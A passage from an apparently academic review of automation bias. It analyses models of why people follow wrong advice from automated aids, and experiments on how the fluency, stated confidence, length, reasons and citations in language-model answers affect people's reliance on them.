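The equation combines parts of several explanations. Its effort and value terms resemble the work and benefits of checking, and people who think highly of the software will expect fewer failures. It also makes predictions that researchers can test with an eye tracker. Dzindolet and colleagues report that making failures more salient had no effect in a 1997 version of the gauge experiment, which seems to count against the model. The result could still fit the model if people looked at the salient gauges more often but failed to register the problem.

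Wickens used the model in an experiment in which participants steered a simulated robotic arm around hazards. Some steered without help, some followed a guidance line, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. Participants practised for several hours and completed six trials in which everything worked. The system then used wrong coordinates that led the arm towards a table. The autopilot group performed best while the automation was right and worst when it failed. Wickens reports that the model accurately predicted the size of this drop in performance.

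The comparison has a confound, though. An arm on autopilot hits the table unless somebody intervenes, while a person following a guidance line has to steer the arm into the table. The autopilot group could therefore have more collisions even if both groups looked at the table equally rarely. Wickens also cites a meta-analysis in which more automation was associated with poorer situation awareness, but describes the effect as weak and notes that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

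In a second experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, it directed one plane into another's path. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, and this first failure harmed their performance much less. The display gave them the raw information to check the advice, which many explanations don't provide.

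A model of eye movements can't explain errors by people who saw and understood the evidence but discounted it. In slides published by the National Academies, Wickens describes automation bias as following the automation's advice without looking at the data behind it. This definition leaves discounting outside the model, much as Parasuraman and Manzey's exclusions do.

### Inferring reliance from people's choices

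In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to infer from people's answers how often they switch to an AI's answer, without making them answer before seeing it. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "boat" and "bear", sometimes with an AI's suggestions and sometimes without.

The model first uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty. These give p, the chance that the person would classify that photograph correctly alone. It then assumes that a person who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer with probability α. When the AI is right,

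chance of a right answer = p + (1 − p) × α

If a person would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time with a correct suggestion, then 0.6 + 0.4α = 0.8, so α, the probability of following the suggestion, is 0.5. The model can also predict how often the person will choose the AI's category when it is wrong. If the person's 40% error rate is divided evenly among 15 wrong categories, the chance of choosing that category unaided is 2.7%. With the suggestion, it rises to 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.5 = 51%.

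Tejeda and colleagues estimated α separately for different levels of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. The 60 participants who saw the AI's suggestions straight away relied on them more when they were unsure themselves, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate. The researchers then tested the model against 75 other people who answered before seeing the suggestions, so the researchers could directly observe when they switched answers. The patterns were similar, though they could easily have differed.

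The participants used the AI well. On average, their strategies were better than 87% to 97% of all the strategies they could have used, depending on which version of the AI they had. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, also found no automation bias in this kind of task. But the conditions were unusually favourable. People are good at recognising everyday objects, the participants had no other task, and in the 2022 experiment they learned the right answer after every photograph.

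The model assumes that people form their own answer before considering the AI's. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption, which rules out people who adopt the AI's answer without making their own prediction. But such people could produce identical data. Someone might copy the AI half the time without looking at the photograph, and ignore the AI the rest of the time. With a correct suggestion, this person would be right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the time. With a wrong one, they would choose the AI's category 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 51% of the time. These are the same figures as before, so α measures how much people rely on the AI, not whether they looked at the photograph.

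An average α can also hide differences between types of people. *Mix and Match* therefore models a population as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using the AI. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that relying on an AI isn't always a calculation of costs and benefits, since emotions such as trust can also drive the decision. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) criticises models that predict decisions well but are too opaque to reveal the mechanisms behind them. All three papers try to infer more about people's psychology from their choices, but different mechanisms can lead to the same choice.

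### A chain of three steps

A simple chain lets the mechanisms coexist. A person with wrong advice in front of them and contradicting evidence available can make a commission error in three ways. They don't look at the evidence, they look without registering it, or they register it and discount it. Let a be the chance of not looking, b the chance that someone who looks doesn't register the evidence, and c the chance that someone who registers it discounts it. If anyone who misses the evidence follows the advice,

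chance of error = a + (1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b)c

which equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The table compares two invented groups who make equally many errors for different reasons.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't look (a) | 40% | 10% |
| Look but don't register (b) | 20% | 20% |
| Register but discount (c) | 10% | 40% |
| Total errors | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Errors if everybody looks | 28% | 52% |
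| Errors if everybody who looks registers the evidence | 46% | 46% |
| Errors if nobody discounts the evidence | 52% | 28% |

Making everybody look at the evidence halves the errors in Group A and barely helps Group B. Stopping people from discounting the evidence does the reverse. Whether a remedy works depends on where a group's errors arise, so an experimenter who tried only one remedy on one group might wrongly conclude that it works, or doesn't, in general. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly concludes that designers should match the support to the task and to the evidence people have for judging the AI's output.

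A remedy for one step also exposes more people to errors at later steps. In Group A, getting everybody to look at the evidence removes the 40 errors per 100 people that came from not looking. But about 11 of those 40 people then fail to register the evidence or discount it, so the total falls by only about 29 errors per 100 people.

The calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a remedy for one step leaves the chances at the other steps unchanged. If an instruction makes everybody in Group A open the readings, but half of them now glance at the readings without registering anything, errors fall only from 56.8% to 55%. Something like this may have happened in AutoCAMS, where the errors split six, four and one across the three steps even though the students had instructions to check.

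The steps show where an error arises, and several of the explanations can apply at each. A person may not look because they are busy, saving effort, sure that the machine is right or content to let it take the blame. Discounting can arise from deference or from anchoring on the aid's answer. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes appraisal errors, in which a person misjudges the options, from action errors, in which a person knowingly picks the worse option. This distinction would divide discounting further, and it matches the two versions of the authority explanation, a mistaken belief in the machine's accuracy and compliance regardless of how accurate the machine is.

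### What 35 recent studies add

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Eleven were about healthcare. They conclude that trust and task complexity are the main causes of automation bias, that professional experience protects best against it, and that getting people to check is the most promising remedy.

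These conclusions don't favour any one mechanism, because trust can affect every step of the chain. Someone who trusts an AI may skip the evidence, skim it or dismiss it. These studies usually measured agreement with wrong advice, which doesn't distinguish between them. Romeo and Conti also use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so the review can't show whether failing to monitor and following wrong advice have the same cause.

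Romeo and Conti recognise that trust alone isn't enough to explain automation bias. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. A 2020 experiment by Sato and colleagues separates trust from attention more directly. Forty people tracked a target while monitoring a system with an imperfect alarm. Those who faced a higher risk trusted the alarm more, especially when they were busy, but still divided their attention well enough to monitor the system. This suggests that trust doesn't always draw attention away from monitoring.

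Other studies in the review support the view that experience with an aid affects how much people later rely on it. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Duan and colleagues found that people carried their trust in one AI over to another, which they didn't usually do with human teammates. The success loop might therefore start before a person has used a particular aid.

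Three of the studies found no general automation bias and attributed people's choices to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. In one, an algorithm's low score gave participants grounds to end a teacher's contract, and they followed it more readily when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it was Dutch. Another tested 124 police officers, who were more likely to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement.

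Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias doesn't explain why some people reluctantly follow wrong AI advice, citing the radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues. But those radiologists followed advice about as often when it was labeled as coming from a human, so the result doesn't show that the machine itself was the cause. If confirmation bias is the cause, people should accept wrong advice mostly when it agrees with what they already thought, and reject it when it doesn't. The five explanations don't predict this pattern. An experimenter could test for it by asking people for their views a week before the advice, then giving half of them wrong advice that agrees with those views and half wrong advice that contradicts them.

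The review's rules for choosing studies limit what it can show about mechanisms. It leaves out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on AI advice, and everything before 2015, including the flight simulator experiments. Accountability reduced both kinds of error in an experiment from 2000, which the review's date limit excludes, and Romeo and Conti say that accountability lacks empirical support. They also excluded studies that neither explored the causes of automation bias in enough depth nor examined it through behaviour. The remaining studies are more relevant as a result, but it is harder to tell how often researchers look for the bias and fail to find it.

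### Whether one mechanism is enough

The best argument for a single attentional account is that it explains a lot with few assumptions. It explains why people miss faults when they have several tasks, why they can open a reading without remembering it, and why a failure makes them look harder. On this view, effort, trust and blame could each lead people to pay less attention, and that inattention would cause the error, so the three need not be rival mechanisms.

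Part of the dispute over what causes automation bias is about wording. A theorist who says that trust in an automated aid makes people less attentive may predict exactly the same results as one who says that trust and attention are two mechanisms. They disagree about facts only if people still make errors because of the aid after taking in the evidence that contradicts it. Inattention can't explain those errors, whatever its causes.

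Some errors don't seem to come from inattention alone. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had read the X-ray, but their estimates still moved in the wrong direction, in a pattern consistent with counting the same evidence twice. A person who gives up a correct answer because a chatbot challenges it without offering an alternative hasn't overlooked any information. Inattention may well be enough to explain most missed alerts in a busy cockpit, but it is hard to see how it alone could explain errors in judgements where people weigh an aid's opinion against their own.

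A model with enough mechanisms can fit any result. Changing a alone lets the three-step chain reproduce any error rate from 0% to 100%, and infinitely many combinations of a, b and c give 56.8%. If a remedy fails, a defender of the model can say that the errors arose at another step. Adding mechanisms is justified only if some possible result would still count against the model.

| Model | A finding that would count against it |
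| --- | --- |
| Attention with feedback loops | In a large experiment, long runs of correct advice don't reduce checking |
| Cognitive, social and motivational processes | No single result, until the framework says which way higher stakes change reliance |
| Network that learns from experience | A warning changes monitoring as much as experiencing a failure does |
| Salience, effort, expectancy and value | People's eyes don't move to a display more often when it is closer or changes more |
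| Switching inferred from choices | The inferred rate differs from the rate at which similar people visibly switch |
| Three-step chain | Separate measurements of the steps fail to predict the total error rate |

The last test would need four groups doing the same task. The experimenter would estimate a in the first group with an eye tracker, and b in the second by interrupting people just after they looked at the evidence and asking what it showed. To estimate c, the experimenter would require people in the third group to state the evidence correctly before deciding. If the estimates were 40%, 20% and 10%, the chain would predict errors in 56.8% of a fourth, uninterrupted group. With 100 people in that group, an error rate of 60% would be compatible with the prediction, but a rate of 80% would mean that the steps affect each other or that the chain omits something.

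## Fluent and confident language model output

Most of the aids described so far gave a category, a number or a short warning. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer with several paragraphs of fluent prose, and its false statements read as smoothly as its true ones. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may mistake this fluency for reliability. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, confident language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

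### What each explanation predicts for prose

The effort explanation predicts that people check smooth text less, because nothing in it makes them stop. Prose also takes a lot of effort to check. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one answer in three contains a mistake. With the costs used earlier ($3 for a check that catches 90% of errors, and $100 for each error), checking every claim costs $60 and saves only $36 on average, so skipping the checks is sensible despite the mistakes.

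If people defer to machines as authorities, they should accept more errors when the text sounds expert. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "expert mimicry" for the citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing that language models produce.

Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the monitor's messages, but a chat window usually shows nothing that could contradict the answer. If the attention explanation is right, putting the source text beside the answer should reduce errors, while polishing the prose should make little difference.

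Anchoring also doesn't predict that polish matters. A full draft sets a starting point for the facts, the structure and even which topics to leave out, but a clumsy draft with the same content would too. The responsibility explanation predicts that people check less when a chatbot seems to share the task, for example by writing "we". On this account, the effect comes from the conversational manner, so a readable encyclopedia article shouldn't have it.

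### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Polished answers tend to be readable, confident, long and full of reasons at the same time. An experimenter has to vary these properties separately to find out which one makes people accept errors. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge.

| Property | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of reading | The bridge opened in 1931, two years before the tunnel. | The bridge, whose opening that of the tunnel followed by two years, had its opening in 1931. |
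| Stated confidence | I'm certain it opened in 1931. | I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1931. |
| Length | It opened in 1931. | It opened in 1931, which is to say that 1931 was the year in which it first opened. |
| Reasons and citations | It opened in 1931. | It opened in 1931, because the builders finished the towers in 1930. |

Only the last row adds anything that a reader could use to judge whether the year is right.

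### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which people read and understand something. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as truer after seeing them in earlier sessions. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a similar effect without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or nearly blended into it, and people judged the easier-to-read statements true slightly more often.

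One explanation for why fluent text seems true is that people have learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. They hear true statements more often than any particular false one, so true statements tend to feel familiar. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were mostly false when they were easy to read, and the participants became more likely to judge hard-to-read statements true. If ease is a learned cue, people who often notice a chatbot's fluent mistakes could learn to ignore how easily its answers read.

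Another claim is that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Of those who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint one. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved.

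The effect of repetition on judged truth has held up much better. Legibility seems to affect judged truth less than repetition does. Tobias Vogel and colleagues reported in 2020 that colour contrast affected judgements of beauty more than judgements of truth, while repetition affected judgements of truth more. Neither repeating a statement nor changing its colour contrast resembles making its prose clearer or more convoluted.

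The failed replications are a problem for the effort explanation of fluent text, which depends on difficult prose triggering checking. The authority explanation assumes only that easy text seems more credible, a claim with stronger evidence. A designer who made a chatbot's answers harder to read to make users more careful would be relying on the weaker claim that difficult prose triggers checking.

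### Stated confidence

The clearest experiments on language model text vary how sure the model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, "I am sure it's" 84% and "I am certain it's" 96%. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. If so, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between "not sure" and "certain".

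Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the exercise with bilingual speakers, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because they never saw the AI's answer, any difference in reliance between phrases had to come from the phrases themselves, rather than from anchoring, persuasive reasons or the length of the reply.

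The researchers also gave models a standard set of exam questions and measured how often they were wrong when they used confident phrases. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a person relies on a confident answer that is wrong. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Language | People relied on confident phrases | Confident answers that were wrong | Relied on and wrong |
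| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty. But participants relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the hedging protected them less than its frequency suggests. They seem to have read Japanese hedging as politeness. The last column is also based on the assumption that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That holds in this experiment, where nobody saw the answers, but a person who reads an absurd answer can reject it however confident it sounds.

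People relied on plain replies such as "The answer is..." even more than on replies that expressed confidence. A model therefore doesn't need to express confidence to sound sure, and if it rarely expresses doubt, people will rely on it more by default.

### Hedges with the answer on the screen

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on complete answers. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any resources they liked. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with linked sources. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The text was otherwise identical.

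| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

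Across all eight questions, participants in the first-person group answered 72.8% correctly, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than the group whose AI never hedged. The breakdown in the table comes from an exploratory analysis, so its details are less certain.

People in the first-person group also seem to have become warier of answers without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, people in this group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. An occasional "I'm not sure" may remind people that the system can be wrong, which a deferential person might otherwise forget. The impersonal group showed no such effect, so the difference could be due to chance.

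The hedges worked partly by making people look for answers elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants said they had based their answer on their own internet search 34% of the time when the system hedged and 23% of the time when it didn't. This fits both the effort explanation, in which people check when they expect to find something, and the responsibility explanation, because a hedge returns responsibility for the task to the user. Five participants said the hedges were there to encourage users to check for themselves.

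Among people who had no AI, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of people whose AI never hedged. The latter group replaced their own search with the AI's answer, which fits the definition of automation bias. But people with the AI spent longer on each question (2.13 minutes, compared with 1.57 minutes for people without it), so if they were avoiding effort, it was the effort of searching rather than reading. They may also have thought they had checked the answers. They reported using the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers but opened a link for only about a third. One participant wrote that a link's title was enough if it agreed with the AI.

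Since the experimenters placed the hedges at random, the hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was wrong. They raised accuracy because the AI was wrong so often. A first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong, so random hedging helps only if the AI is right less than 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0) = 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is 57%. By the same calculation, if an AI is right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9. A developer therefore shouldn't expect to help users by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer.

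### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both the stated confidence and the length of explanations. They asked three language models to explain their answers to exam or trivia questions while sounding unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or omitted, leaving only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The 179 participants each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model was right.

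People's estimates rose with the model's stated confidence. They were also higher with long explanations than with short ones, and higher with short ones than with none. Yet readers of long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the chance that a person gives a higher estimate to a random right answer than to a random wrong one. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, where 0.5 is chance. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

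The longer answers also contained more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that extra words alone persuade people. A fair test of length would use answers padded with repetition, as in the bridge example. Changing the stated confidence also changed the content. When told to sound unsure about a physics question, one model gave reasons to doubt its answer. Only the one-sentence answers differed in confidence alone.

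In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants' only task was to judge whether AI-generated answers about a document were accurate. They used the full document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Participants judged as well with the passages as with the full document, and faster. They were also fast with the model's explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long. The effort explanation would predict this if long answers make people more inclined to rely on the model's explanation instead of checking the answer themselves.

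### Reasons and sources

Kim, Liao and colleagues then tested the effects of reasons and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight obscure yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a paragraph of supporting reasons, and half of each came with three links. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant. Participants could open them but were told not to search the internet themselves.

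| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding reasons to an answer increased agreement with it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of the right answers given on their own but only 28% of those given with reasons, so the reasons seem to have satisfied their curiosity as well as persuading them.

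The high agreement with wrong answers overstates how much people relied on Theta. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants would have made the same mistake alone. The switching model that Tejeda and colleagues used for photographs can separate the two, with p now the chance of being right without following Theta and α the chance of switching to Theta's answer. On a yes-or-no question,

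agreement when right = p + (1 − p)α

agreement when wrong = (1 − p) + pα

The two add up to 1 + α, so the table gives α directly, and p follows.

| What came with the answer | Chance of switching to Theta's answer (α) | Chance of being right without following Theta (p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45% | 40% |
| Reasons | 61% | 44% |
| Links | 42% | 54% |
| Reasons and links | 57% | 53% |

On this reading, reasons mainly made people more willing to follow Theta, while links mainly helped them find the right answer. The calculation assumes that people switch equally often to right and wrong answers, which may not hold if some of the reasons were visibly bad. The reasons also made the answers much longer, so the added length could partly explain why people were more willing to follow Theta.

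Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them and about 20% for those who had none. The linked sources were usually accurate, so people who opened one and still answered wrong may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant sentence, or believed Theta anyway.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. Readers could check these answers against their own explanations, much as an operator can check an automated message against a gauge. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped,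 but most people either didn't notice them or didn't act on them. However, the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, and those questions may also have been easier.

The benefit of citations depends on the sources they link to. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, earlier experiments found that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they barely support the claim. Someone who doesn't open a citation can't tell whether it supports the claim and can treat it only as a sign of expertise, so the authority explanation predicts that it will increase that person's errors. A good citation makes the claim easier to check for someone who opens it.

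### "Cognitive surrender"

Fluency is central to the theory Shaw and Nave (2026) propose in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing one's own, and distinguish it from deliberately handing over a defined task, as one does with a calculator. They expect people to surrender when the AI's output is fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative, and to think harder when it is awkward or surprising.

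Three experiments with 1,372 participants used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test with an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot made participants more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

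Shaw and Nave call the rise and fall in accuracy the signature of cognitive surrender. But anyone who gives some weight to advice, even after thinking carefully about how much to trust it, will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. The pattern suggests surrender more strongly for these puzzles than it would for trivia, because most adults can check the answers with a little arithmetic. Recording how long people spent on an answer after reading the chatbot's would help to distinguish surrender from a considered decision to trust it.

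The later experiments added either time pressure or both payment for correct answers and feedback after each question. Neither change removed the pattern, though payment and feedback may have weakened it. That would fit the effort explanation, but feedback also lets people discover that the chatbot makes mistakes, which lowers its authority. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less, or scored lower on a test of reasoning.

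None of the experiments varied how well the chatbot wrote, so the claim that fluent output causes surrender is still an untested prediction. The claim that awkward output prevents surrender resembles an earlier finding about faint fonts, which failed to replicate on the same kind of test.

### Tests of fluency itself

Sánchez's review covered peer-reviewed work up to August 2026 and left out preprints. Two more recent lines of research nearly fill the gap. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) compares AI translations written to be readable with others that stay closer to the original. It varies fluency on purpose, but it measures how good people think the translation is, not whether they accept a mistake in it. A readable translation may also leave out some of the original, which changes the content along with the style.

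*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured the readability of an AI assistant's answers in an experiment on warmth and personalisation. It used the Flesch reading ease score:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Neither readability nor length predicted how far the assistant changed people's minds. This is weak evidence against an effect of fluency, because the researchers didn't assign readability at random, and it changed along with the warmth and personalisation they did assign. The readability formula also measures only words per sentence and syllables per word, so a muddled argument in short words and short sentences gets a high score. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, and halving the sentence length raises this to about 70.

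The gap that Sánchez identified therefore still seems open. An experiment to settle the matter would give people the same claims, some of them wrong, in easy and difficult prose and count how many wrong ones they accept.

Trials with physicians show that fluent advice can mislead them, but not that its fluency is responsible. Sánchez describes one in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Poorly written suggestions with the same errors might have misled them just as much.

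The other trial suggests the opposite. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If fluent prose reliably made doctors defer, those with access should have scored much closer to 92%. The adjusted difference between the groups was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so access closed at most about half of the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-4 alone. The doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed good suggestions. The trial didn't test these possibilities, but it shows that well-written advice can fail to persuade people even when it is right.

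### When confident wording deserves belief

Following a confident answer is reasonable if the model is right more often when it sounds confident. In the tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o answered about 81% of the English questions correctly overall and about 89% of those on which it used a confident phrase, so the phrase raised the odds of a right answer from 4.3 to 1 to 7.9 to 1. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, was right 67% of the time overall and 64% of the time when it sounded confident, so its confident phrases did not indicate a right answer. A person who reads "I'm certain" can't tell from the words alone whether the answer is more likely than usual to be right.

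People often can't do better than accept the model's answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Changing more answers would therefore probably have made them less accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned to their own answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether an answer was right, but their own final answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one.

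An answer with no stated confidence can also be informative, depending on how often the model outputs a guess instead of "I don't know".

A guessing rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a model's answers are wrong. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest,

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

The table applies this to invented guessing rates and levels of knowledge.

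| Guessing rate | Answers that are wrong if the model knows 60% | Answers that are wrong if it knows 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 29% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 3% | 0.6% |

If a model guesses 5% of the time, getting an answer at all is good evidence that the answer is right, and a user can reasonably skip most checks. If it guesses 60% of the time, a direct answer to an obscure question is worth checking, but an answer to an easy question may not be. A person who keeps the same checking habits across chatbots will check some too much or others too little.

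### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One factorial experiment, which varies several things at once and independently, could test most of the predictions. Participants would answer yes-or-no questions outside their knowledge, with a chatbot's answer on the screen, no other task and no time limit. Half of the answers would be wrong. Every answer would contain the same reasons in about the same number of words, and the experimenter would vary four things:

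- The prose is easy or convoluted.
- The chatbot says it is certain or not sure.
- A source passage that settles the question is beside the answer or behind a slow link.
- The chatbot says the result will go out under both their names or under the participant's alone.

These make 16 versions, and each participant would see every version once, with different questions. Participants would first watch the chatbot answer practice questions. Answers worded as certain and answers worded as unsure would be right equally often, so the wording would not indicate whether an answer was right. Another group would answer the questions without the chatbot.

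| Explanation | Easy prose | Certain wording | Passage beside the answer | Both names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | No change | No change | Far fewer errors | No change |
| Effort | More errors, but only when the passage is behind the link | More errors, but only when the passage is behind the link | Far fewer errors | No change |
| Authority | More errors wherever the passage is | More errors wherever the passage is | No change | No change |
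| Anchoring | No change | No change | Slightly fewer errors | No change |
| Responsibility | No change | Little change | Fewer errors, if people had handed over only the checking | More errors |

The most informative result would be whether easy prose still increases errors when the passage is beside the answer. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers in easy prose and 50% in convoluted prose when the passage is behind the link. If both figures fall to 30% when the passage is beside the answer, easy prose had been discouraging people from checking the passage. If they fall to 40% and 30%, easy prose makes people believe the chatbot over the evidence.

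Detecting that ten-point difference between the two effects would take about 3,100 judgements of wrong answers, or about 390 people judging eight each. The passage also mustn't be too clear. If only 3% of people accept a wrong answer with the passage beside it, easy prose can make almost no difference, and the authority explanation would seem wrong even if it were right.
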